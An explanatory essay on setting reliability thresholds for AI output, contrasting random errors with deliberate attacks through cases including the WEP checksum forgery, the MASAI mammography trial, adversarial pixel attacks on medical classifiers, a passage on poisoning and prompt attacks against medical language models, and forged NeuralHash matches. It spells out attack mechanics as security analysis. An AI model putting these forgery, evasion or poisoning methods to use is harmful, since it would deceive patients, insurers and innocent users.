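# Reliability thresholds for AI output: random failure and deliberate attack

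## Random failure and deliberate attack

The acceptance threshold is the highest error rate at which people still use an AI system's output. One error in a hundred may be acceptable for film recommendations, while one in a million may be too many for a car's brakes, because brake errors do more harm. The right threshold also depends on whether errors happen at random or someone who gains from them is looking for them.

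Suppose a company uses an AI model to read its suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts due, and the model misreads one invoice in a hundred. If the errors come from smudged scans and odd layouts, some lead to overpayment and others to underpayment, the accounts department catches a good share of them at the end of the month, and the company may well do better than it did with typists. Now suppose a dishonest supplier discovers that a certain arrangement of figures makes the model read 1,000 as 10,000. The model still reads 99% of ordinary test invoices correctly, but that supplier can make it misread his own invoices whenever he wants.

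The company started in a benign setting, where nobody is trying to make the system fail and errors arise by chance or from ordinary difficulty. The relevant measure there is the failure rate, the share of ordinary uses in which the output is wrong. The supplier's discovery puts the company in an adversarial setting, where someone gains from the system's errors and can look for them or cause them. The company now needs to know the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attacks, or of attacked targets, in which the attacker gets what they want. This rate has to be reported with its unit. If a fraudster sends 200 forged invoices to each of 50 companies, and 25 of the companies each pay one, the attack success rate is 50% per company and 0.25% per invoice.

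An attack success rate also means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they control and what they want. For the invoices, the attacker might be a supplier who knows which software the company uses, controls the layout of their own invoices and wants an overpayment. The threat model should also include an attempt budget *k*, the number of tries the attacker is assumed to have before someone notices. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a textbook chapter, advises designers to write down every assumption a system's security depends on, since one hole may be enough to let an attacker in.

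### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Security engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham discussed cryptographic protocols, the exchanges by which computers establish who they are talking to. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham attributed this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. They called a network under such an opponent's control "Satan's computer", which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the more common job of programming Murphy's computer, named after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. In the *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Bruce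 Schneier (2001) explained that a reliable program has to cope with random faults, while a secure one has to cope with an intelligent person who chooses how and when it fails and can then make it fail again.

One of their cases involves a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight, while its mainframes were busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, entered his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He taught other criminals the trick, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. Wear and tear would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest of the strip intact, so the bank could have watched ten million honest withdrawals without seeing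 the flaw.

A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson and Needham describe a protocol, published by Denning and Sacco in 1982, whose flaw went unnoticed for twelve years. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen. Honest users had no reason to do the unusual things that would have exposed either flaw. LibreTexts adds that Alice will complain if she can't read a file she is supposed to be able to read. To keep Lucifer from reading it, the designer has to block every route to the file, because Lucifer needs only one and has no reason to report it.

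### A checksum that catches noise and passes forgeries

The gap between the two standards can be very wide, and in one old case we can calculate it exactly. A cyclic redundancy code, or CRC, is a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver recomputes the number from the message that arrives and discards the message if the two numbers differ. CRC-32, a common version, produces 32 binary digits.

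*Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data Integrity* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how often corrupted data passes an error-detection check. If noise scrambles the data completely, a check of *n* bits matches by chance with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for CRC-32 is one in 4,294,967,296. A link that garbled a million messages a day would let one through about every twelve years. When noise flips only a few bits, a well-chosen CRC does better, because it detects every error that flips fewer than a certain number of bits.

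These figures assume that bit errors are random and independent. Koopman and colleagues note that every code of this kind fails to detect particular patterns of a few flipped bits, and they warn that their general results may not hold where errors follow a pattern. The assumption is fair in most aircraft electronics, since electrical noise has no tendency to produce the undetectable patterns, but a person who knows how the code is calculated can produce them deliberately.

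Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the encryption scheme in the original Wi-Fi standard, relied on the CRC-32 checksum to stop people from tampering with messages in transit. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001) showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that the checksum gave no protection against tampering.

Their attack needs only one operation, XOR, written ⊕. It compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Applying XOR twice with the same string restores the original. WEP takes a message M, attaches its checksum c(M), and XORs the whole with a secret stream of bits, S, that only the sender and receiver can generate. What travels over the air is

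C = ⟨M, c(M)⟩ ⊕ S

The weakness is that CRCs are linear, which here means that the checksum of two strings XORed together equals the XOR of their checksums: c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y). An attacker therefore chooses a change D, computes c(D), and XORs both into the intercepted message:

C ⊕ ⟨D, c(D)⟩ = ⟨M ⊕ D, c(M) ⊕ c(D)⟩ ⊕ S = ⟨M ⊕ D, c(M ⊕ D)⟩ ⊕ S

The right-hand side is a valid encryption of the altered message and its correct checksum. The receiver decrypts it, finds that the checksum matches the message, and accepts it. The attacker does not need to know the key or M.

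Suppose a message has two blocks of four bits, and its checksum is the XOR of the blocks, which is linear like a CRC. An attacker wants to flip the first bit.

| | First block | Second block | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1010 | 0110 | 1100 |
| Secret stream | 0111 | 1001 | 0101 |
| Sent over the air | 1101 | 1111 | 1001 |
| Attacker's change | 1000 | 0000 | 1000 |
| Arrives at the receiver | 0101 | 1111 | 0001 |
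| After decryption | 0010 | 0110 | 0100 |

The XOR of 0010 and 0110 is 0100, so the forged message passes. It would pass every time, with any message and any secret stream.

The change can benefit the attacker. *Message Modification*, a slide from a 2001 talk on the attack, gives the example of altering the dollar amount in a funds transfer. Borisov and colleagues also described rewriting the destination address of an encrypted packet so that the Wi-Fi access point decrypts the packet and forwards it to the attacker.

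So the same check misses about one in four billion random scramblings but every forgery of this kind. Lengthening the CRC to 64 bits would cut the random misses by another factor of four billion, but it would not stop the forger, who would do the same sum with longer numbers because all CRCs are linear. *Message Authentication in WEP*, another slide from the talk, adds that a lower layer of the protocol already had a CRC to catch random bit errors. The second CRC was there for security, a purpose it was unsuited to.

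WEP lacked a keyed message authentication code, a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Someone without the key cannot work out the right tag for an altered message. Borisov and colleagues recommended SHA1-HMAC and stressed the need for a key, because an attacker who has learned the full text of a single packet can inject new ones if any unkeyed function replaces the CRC. With a sound keyed code, the attacker has to guess the tag. For a full 160-bit tag, each guess has about a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of being right, roughly the same as random noise. Only then does a low probability of error mean the same thing for deliberate attack as for random failure.

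### What an attacker changes

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that ordinary use produces, but an attacker can choose different inputs. If a model misreads 1% of invoices, a fraudster can try to send only invoices from that 1%. The measured accuracy of 99% is still correct for ordinary invoices, but it doesn't predict how accurately the model will read the fraudster's. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a WEP message were undetectable, but the attacker used only those changes.

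Errors also stop being independent when someone is attacking the system. In a benign setting, a smudge on one scan doesn't make a smudge on the next more likely, so a company can plan for about ten errors in a thousand invoices. A deliberate trick that works once tends to keep working until someone repairs the system, and it spreads, as when the cash-machine fraudster taught his method to others. Borisov and colleagues expected something similar with Wi-Fi. They thought modifying a network card to transmit forged packets would take real effort, but only once, because someone could then post the modified software on a website for anyone to use.

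Attacks also tend to cause larger losses per error. A random fault in a payment message might change the date, the reference number or the padding, and would often do little harm. A thief would change the amount or the account number in the largest payment within reach. The average loss per error in ordinary operation is therefore too low for attacks, and calculating a threshold requires a separate figure for them.

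### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who knows nothing about a system's weak points can simply try again. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Attempts (*k*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.01% |
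|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 69 tries. A company that wants to hold the overall risk to 1% against someone with 100 tries needs to keep the attacker's chance of success to about 0.01% per try, a hundredth of what it could allow for a single attempt.

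Errors accumulate in honest use by the same arithmetic. A firm that processes a hundred invoices at a 1% failure rate also has a 63% chance of at least one mistake. But one mistake still leaves the firm with ninety-nine good results, whereas a fraudster may need only one success and can discard the failures if they have little consequence, as is often the case. For example, an attacker redirecting a WEP packet also has to correct a second checksum whose current value may be unknown. In an example from Borisov and colleagues, four of the possible corrections are each right more than 3% of the time, and the access point silently ignores a wrong guess, so the attacker can send the next one.

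That example also breaks the formula's assumption of independence. Each wrong guess rules out one candidate, so the chances add up to more than 12% after four tries. The chance of success can also be lower than the formula predicts, if a defence that stops one attack stops all similar ones. The attacks on AI agents in the section on prompt injection show how large these differences are in practice.

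### Measuring reliability when nobody is attacking

AI developers have recently begun to test for repeated success when there is no attacker, too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wanted to measure what they call the reliability floor, meaning whether a model gets an easy task right every time, rather than whether it can get a hard task right at least once.

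On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter test groups the questions into 136 families, each made of one original and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which requires 16 correct answers in a row (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that measure, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

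The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each of sixteen answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would answer all sixteen correctly in only 61% of the families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try score of 97.8%, which would imply 70%, but it reached 92.4%. The errors must therefore be concentrated, with the model close to perfect on most families and repeatedly wrong on a few. Visual perception alone accounts for 73% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded. This concentration helps ordinary users, who can learn not to give the model such tasks, but it is just as helpful to anyone who wants the model to fail, because a question it has already answered wrongly is a good one to try again.

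The researchers kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. This is already a mild search for errors, so the exam's scores are not failure rates for everyday use. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Where nobody is attacking a system, comparing its average result with the average human one can be enough to justify using it, even if it still makes mistakes.

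## Breast-cancer screening: accepted on average accuracy

Breast-cancer screening is one of the least adversarial settings for AI. A woman who has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, wants the radiologist to find any cancer and gains nothing from a wrong answer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about five women in a thousand. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so screening programmes want software to take over some of this work.

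Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main result in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

The AI system, Transpara, gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all examinations meant to fall at each level. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists turned on after looking at the images without them. The system flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The AI never cleared or recalled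 anyone by itself. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the flagged women, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

Most of the reduction in reading came from women with low scores, among whom a second radiologist has very few cancers to find. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) analysed the first 80,000 women and counted six cancers among the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Among the 2,875 who scored 10, they counted 208, or one in 14.

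| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it cleared. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings, count as missed. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the sensitivities are 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%.

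The rise in sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer that turned up later. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm, and a few might never have caused trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to lead to needless treatment.

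### How good was good enough

The researchers had to set their standard before they saw the results, and they defined it relative to existing practice. By the trial's count, two experienced radiologists miss about a quarter of cancers, so requiring near-perfect AI would have held the software to a standard that the current service doesn't meet.

Lång and colleagues used the interval cancer rate as their main measure because interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. The AI would pass if it led to at most 20% more of them. The researchers say they chose this margin by considering both missed cancers and reading workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase means one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women, which they were prepared to accept to save radiologists a lot of time. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside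 the margin. At a safety check after 80,000 women, the researchers could also have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate was 6.1.

A screening programme also has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, since an AI that recalled everyone would miss nothing. False alarms cause anxiety and sometimes lead to a biopsy. In MASAI, the AI group did better on cancers and about the same on false alarms, but other systems involve a trade-off. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The study counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, a much stricter test than MASAI's. The AI caught 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader 43.7%,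 but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women and the human 5.5%. That is about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer caught. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the section on calculating a threshold puts into a formula.

An AI with good average accuracy can also do badly for one group of patients. If it found 90% of cancers in four-fifths of patients and 40% in the rest, its overall sensitivity would still be 80%. Gommers and colleagues found that the AI group's advantage held across ages and breast densities. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. But MASAI did not record ethnicity. The British study did, and among women of mixed ethnicity the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's. There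 were only 1,132 of these women and few had cancer, so the gap may be due to chance. Even a very large study can include too few people from a small group to settle whether the AI is accurate enough for them.

### Why the average is a fair guide

The women screened next year will resemble those in the trial, and they don't pick scans that the AI reads badly. The AI may have a blind spot, possibly for invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without, though that difference too may be chance. Such a blind spot would lead to deaths, but it would not make the tumour more common. In the invoice example, by contrast, the dishonest supplier sent more of the invoices that the model misread.

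No one gets repeated tries at making the system fail, either. Most women in the Swedish programme attend screening every eighteen months to two years, and a woman whose cancer is missed doesn't want to reproduce the error or teach others how to. So a failure rate measured on 53,000 women is a reasonable forecast for the next 53,000, provided the women, the scanners and the software stay much the same.

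The inputs an AI system receives in use often don't resemble the ones it was tested on, a problem researchers call distribution shift. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues also found that a cut-off set on older data was wrong for new scans. In 2023 they installed the Google system at 12 London sites, where it read new scans without influencing anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set its cut-off for recalling a woman. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter cut-off lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked scans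 as well as before. Its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

Distribution shift can ruin average accuracy as thoroughly as an attack can, but it calls for a different response. A scanner upgrade changes thousands of images in the same way, so a jump in the recall rate can reveal it within weeks. Once staff have found a new cut-off, it should work until something else changes, because a scanner doesn't adapt to the cut-off as an attacker would. A fall in sensitivity is harder to spot, since interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Lång and colleagues therefore regard continuous monitoring as a condition of using such systems, and planned to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers could rerun them through updated software.

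### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, argues that medicine has adversaries and that they are mostly after money. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to pay. Some doctors already "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided.

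Other cases are less clear-cut. On its website, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome when a patient was obese, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It advised them to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes for their effect on the insurer's decision.

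Finlayson and colleagues then imagined an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if an AI classifies the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking whose mole it was, the dermatologist could use the right patient's photograph and make changes to its pixels that are too small for anyone to see.

That last step was already technically possible. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three image classifiers and attacked them. Their main method calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards the wrong answer. It shifts every pixel a little in that direction, trims any change that exceeds a small limit, and repeats this 20 times. They ran it once with full access to the target model, and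 once on a separately trained stand-in of the same design.

| Accuracy on | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Images altered with access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Images altered using the stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

Finlayson and colleagues also covered part of each image with a patch. When the patch came from another real medical image, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. When they had access to the model and computed the patch to mislead it, accuracy fell below 1%. They estimated that their pixel changes had a near-zero probability of arising by chance, so a screening trial would not have come across them, just as radio noise would not have forged a WEP message.

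Zhou, Zuley and colleagues later extended the threat to mammography in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained image generators to add a tumour to a healthy mammogram or remove one from a cancerous mammogram. The altered images reversed the AI's answer in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had originally got right, including 42 of the 44 cancers. Five breast radiologists who were looking for fakes each spotted between 29% and 71% of them. A more accurate AI would not necessarily help, because "no cancer" is a fair reading of an image from which the tumour has been removed. However, the attacker needs access to the hospital's image files, which a patient doesn't normally have.

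Language models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) manipulated both open and proprietary models on questions of prevention, diagnosis and treatment, using either malicious instructions or corrupted training data. The corrupted data barely changed the models' overall scores on medical benchmarks, so a hospital that checked only average accuracy could have accepted a sabotaged model.

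Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical image models can be easier to fool than models for everyday photographs, but that simple detectors identified the altered medical images with an AUC above 98%. This is encouraging for defending against existing attacks, though an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it too.

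All of these attacks took place in laboratories. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attacks had not yet appeared in health care, though cruder manipulation of claims was extremely common. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, added that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, because no insurers or regulators were known to use image-reading AI to approve anything. In January 2026, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* still used a hypothetical hospital network, with 250 corrupted images among a million, to illustrate how patients might be harmed. The motive is well documented in billing and the means exist, but there is still no good public evidence that anyone has attacked a diagnostic image reader in a clinic this way.

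Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether attacks were the biggest worry about medical machine learning, and put distribution shift first in a list of more pressing problems. He suggested asking of each system whether the people who supply the data want something different from the people who run it. In Swedish screening they don't, so nobody has a reason to commit fraud. Preparing for an attacker anyway could do harm, because the general defences available in 2019 made models noticeably less accurate, and a programme that adopted them might miss real cancers.

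For an insurer that lets an AI approve payments, the answer is yes. Monitoring that catches a scanner upgrade would probably miss a doctor who has learned which images get approved, because fifty altered images among 50,000 would move the approval rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that the camera or scanner store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that an investigator could tell whether it was later changed. This would expose altered pixels without reducing the model's accuracy, but it would not expose a misleading patch stuck to the lens or a camera angle chosen to get the claim approved.

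## Apple's photo-matching system: a one-in-a-trillion error rate and forged matches

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. A missed image would leave nobody worse off than before, but matches on harmless photos could lead Apple to report an innocent person for a very serious crime. Apple therefore promised in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that the rate of false accusations would be less than one account in a trillion per year.

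The system looked only for copies of pictures that child-safety organisations already had on file. To recognise resized or black-and-white copies, Apple used a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), Apple's version, NeuralHash, first uses a neural network to reduce the picture to 128 numbers that describe its visual features. It then turns these numbers into 96 bits, each recording which side of a fixed plane the numbers fall on. Similar pictures produce similar numbers, which mostly fall on the same sides, so their codes are identical or nearly identical.

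The phone would compare each photo's code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a low-resolution copy. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result of any individual comparison. Apple's servers could open an account's matching vouchers only after the account reached a set number of matches, initially 30. This relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that 30 are enough to reconstruct it but fewer give no information about it.

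### Why Apple chose 30 matches

Apple compared 100 million photos that contained no CSAM with the list and got three false matches, according to its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021). It got none from about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, but this is weak evidence because a sample of that size would usually produce no false matches even at a rate of one in a million. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million for all photos, about 33 times the rate in the first test. It also assumed that every customer had more photos than the largest real library, and then looked for a threshold that would keep the risk below one in a trillion.

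Say that a library has *n* photos, and that each has a probability *p* of a false match, independently of the others. The expected number of false matches is λ = *np*. When matches are rare, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *j* of them as e^(−λ) λʲ / *j*!. The chance of *t* or more is the sum of these terms from *t* upwards, and for a small λ nearly all of it comes from the first term:

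P(at least *t* matches) ≈ e^(−λ) λᵗ / *t*!

With 100,000 photos and *p* = 10⁻⁶, λ is 0.1. For 30 matches, the formula gives 0.905 × 10⁻³⁰ / (2.65 × 10³²), or about 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

| Matches needed to flag the account | Chance of a false flag, 100,000 photos |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8 in 100 million |
| 8 | 2 in 10 trillion |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |

A threshold of eight matches would have been enough to meet the one-in-a-trillion target for this library. With a threshold of 30, the risk reaches one in a trillion only when a library has about 5.8 million photos, which is consistent with Apple's statement that it had assumed an unrealistically large library.

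### Errors that come together

This calculation holds only if one false match does not make another more likely. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's 100 million test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. Later tests supported the objection. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 cases in which different-looking pictures had the same code. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their results.

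They also estimated that in a set of 100 million such face photos, about 5.5% would share a code with a different-looking photo in the set. Apple would have flagged a much smaller share, because it compared photos only with its list, not with each other.

A threshold of 30 matches can work even if the per-photo error rate is far higher than Apple assumed. Twelve matches among some 20 billion possible pairs of faces is a rate of about six in ten billion. If someone has 100,000 portraits of this kind and the list contains 100,000 codes from similar portraits, each photo has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of a false match, almost sixty times Apple's figure. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is still only a little over one in a trillion.

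False matches that occur together are a bigger problem. Apple designed NeuralHash to give nearly identical photos the same code, so if someone takes 30 such photos of a birthday cake and one matches the list by accident, the others probably will too. Unless the system counts near-duplicates only once, the chance that those 30 photos get the account flagged is about one in a million.

### Thirty forged photos

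An attacker can deliberately produce false matches. Apple had already included NeuralHash in an earlier version of its phone software, and in mid-August 2021 a programmer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of it. Hours later someone produced a collision (two different images with the same code), according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a post on Michael Tsai's blog. Apple replied that it intended to use a different version.

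Struppek and colleagues then studied the weakness systematically. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used the codes of 20,580 dog photos in place of the codes of illegal images. They tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each would match one of the dog photos, and succeeded for 90.81% of them. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour, but many looked almost the same as the originals.

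So the attack succeeded on 91% of pictures, whereas Apple had assumed a failure rate of one in a million per picture. Anyone who has NeuralHash can test forgeries in advance and send only those that match. The chance of reaching an account's threshold of 30 matches is then close to 1, provided the victim's phone uploads the pictures to iCloud. If someone sent 30 forgeries without testing them, all 30 would match only about 5.5% of the time (0.908³⁰ ≈ 0.055).

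Thirty accidental matches require 30 separate errors, and multiplying that many small probabilities gives a number like 10⁻⁶³. Thirty forged matches can all result from one person's decision to send them. Raising the threshold to 60 would make accidental flags far rarer but, like lengthening CRC-32, would not stop a forger, who would only have to send twice as many pictures.

If Apple had a billion accounts, one false flag per trillion accounts a year would mean one every thousand years. A single successful forger would cause as many false flags as random error would in that time. In *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, published on Educated Guesswork, the security engineer Eric Rescorla called Apple's procedure fairly reasonable if there is no adversary, but wrote that it "doesn't work at all for the adversarial case".

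The attacker needs to know some codes on the list, which Apple planned to encrypt. Rescorla expected some codes to leak anyway, because anyone who knew that a particular image was on the list could compute its code. Struppek and colleagues also showed that slight changes to a picture could stop it from matching, which would help people hide real abuse images. This weakness mattered less to Apple's design, since anyone could avoid the check by turning off uploads to iCloud.

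### The second hash and the human reviewers

Apple's threat model review allowed for forged matches, so Bruce Schneier was a little unfair when he complained the same month, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021), that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". Once an account reached the threshold, Apple's servers would run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies. If these also matched, a human reviewer would look at them, and Apple would close the account and report its owner only if the reviewer confirmed that the pictures showed abuse.

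Rescorla pointed out that the second hash has to be secret as well as independent, or an attacker could make a picture that matches both. Keeping it on Apple's servers helps because an attacker couldn't extract it from a phone and would learn very little about whether a forgery had passed. Apple could also replace it if it leaked. Attackers can test forgeries against NeuralHash on their own computers almost without limit, but they might get only a few tries against the second hash.

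It is harder to judge whether the two hashes would fail independently. In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Rescorla guessed that the second hash might be structured like NeuralHash but use different features. If so, a picture that fooled one might be more likely than usual to fool the other. He suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the two overlapped. Apple's review does not include any.

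Human reviewers are a strong protection against false reports to the police, since someone who sees thirty holiday photos will not report them as abuse. They are less useful against an attacker who wants to disrupt the system. Struppek and colleagues warned that forged images spread across many devices could produce a flood of false alarms, and Rescorla also doubted that review would work well at very high volume. Reviewers could also find it hard to judge borderline cases from low-resolution copies.

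Apple's reply therefore deals fairly well with the most serious form of the objection, in which forged pictures alone get an innocent person reported. But the one-in-a-trillion figure is still an estimate of random error only. Users would depend on a secret hash and the reviewers' judgement to protect them from a forger, and Apple published no error rate for either.

The review covered in more detail another kind of attacker, a government that forces a child-safety organisation to add other images to the list. Apple planned to use only codes supplied by organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, and the reviewers would again reject anything that wasn't abuse. Rescorla replied that two governments could agree to add each other's images. A second perceptual hash would not help then if its list contained the same images.

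Apple delayed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022 (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, later cited risks well beyond forged matches, saying that the scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to "bulk surveillance". The collisions added to the criticism, but there is no good evidence that they were the deciding factor in Apple's decision.

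### Attacks on perceptual hashes by 2026

More than 150 organisations still use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing tool that dates from 2009. Its supporters often cite a false-positive rate of one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, in which he didn't explain how he had arrived at it. In their own test on 202,599 photos of faces, a commonly recommended setting gave 32 false matches. A stricter setting gave only one, but it missed about 24% of the near-identical pictures.

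Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's exact design, so PhotoDNA's history gives some idea of how long a secret hash stays secret. Leaked code eventually let outsiders run it. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, then worked out a mathematical description that gave identical results on a large set of test images. Their attacks, which included forging matches and avoiding detection, succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use. Apple's second hash would have been better protected, since Apple didn't plan to share it with anything like 150 organisations, but it might not have stayed secret either.

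Attackers may not need to know the hash's design. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) describes attack programs that language models wrote and improved. On 30 pairs of images, the programs matched or beat earlier attacks of this kind on NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and two other hashes, with fewer queries. They still needed to submit pictures to the hash and get the resulting codes back, which Apple's servers would not have allowed.

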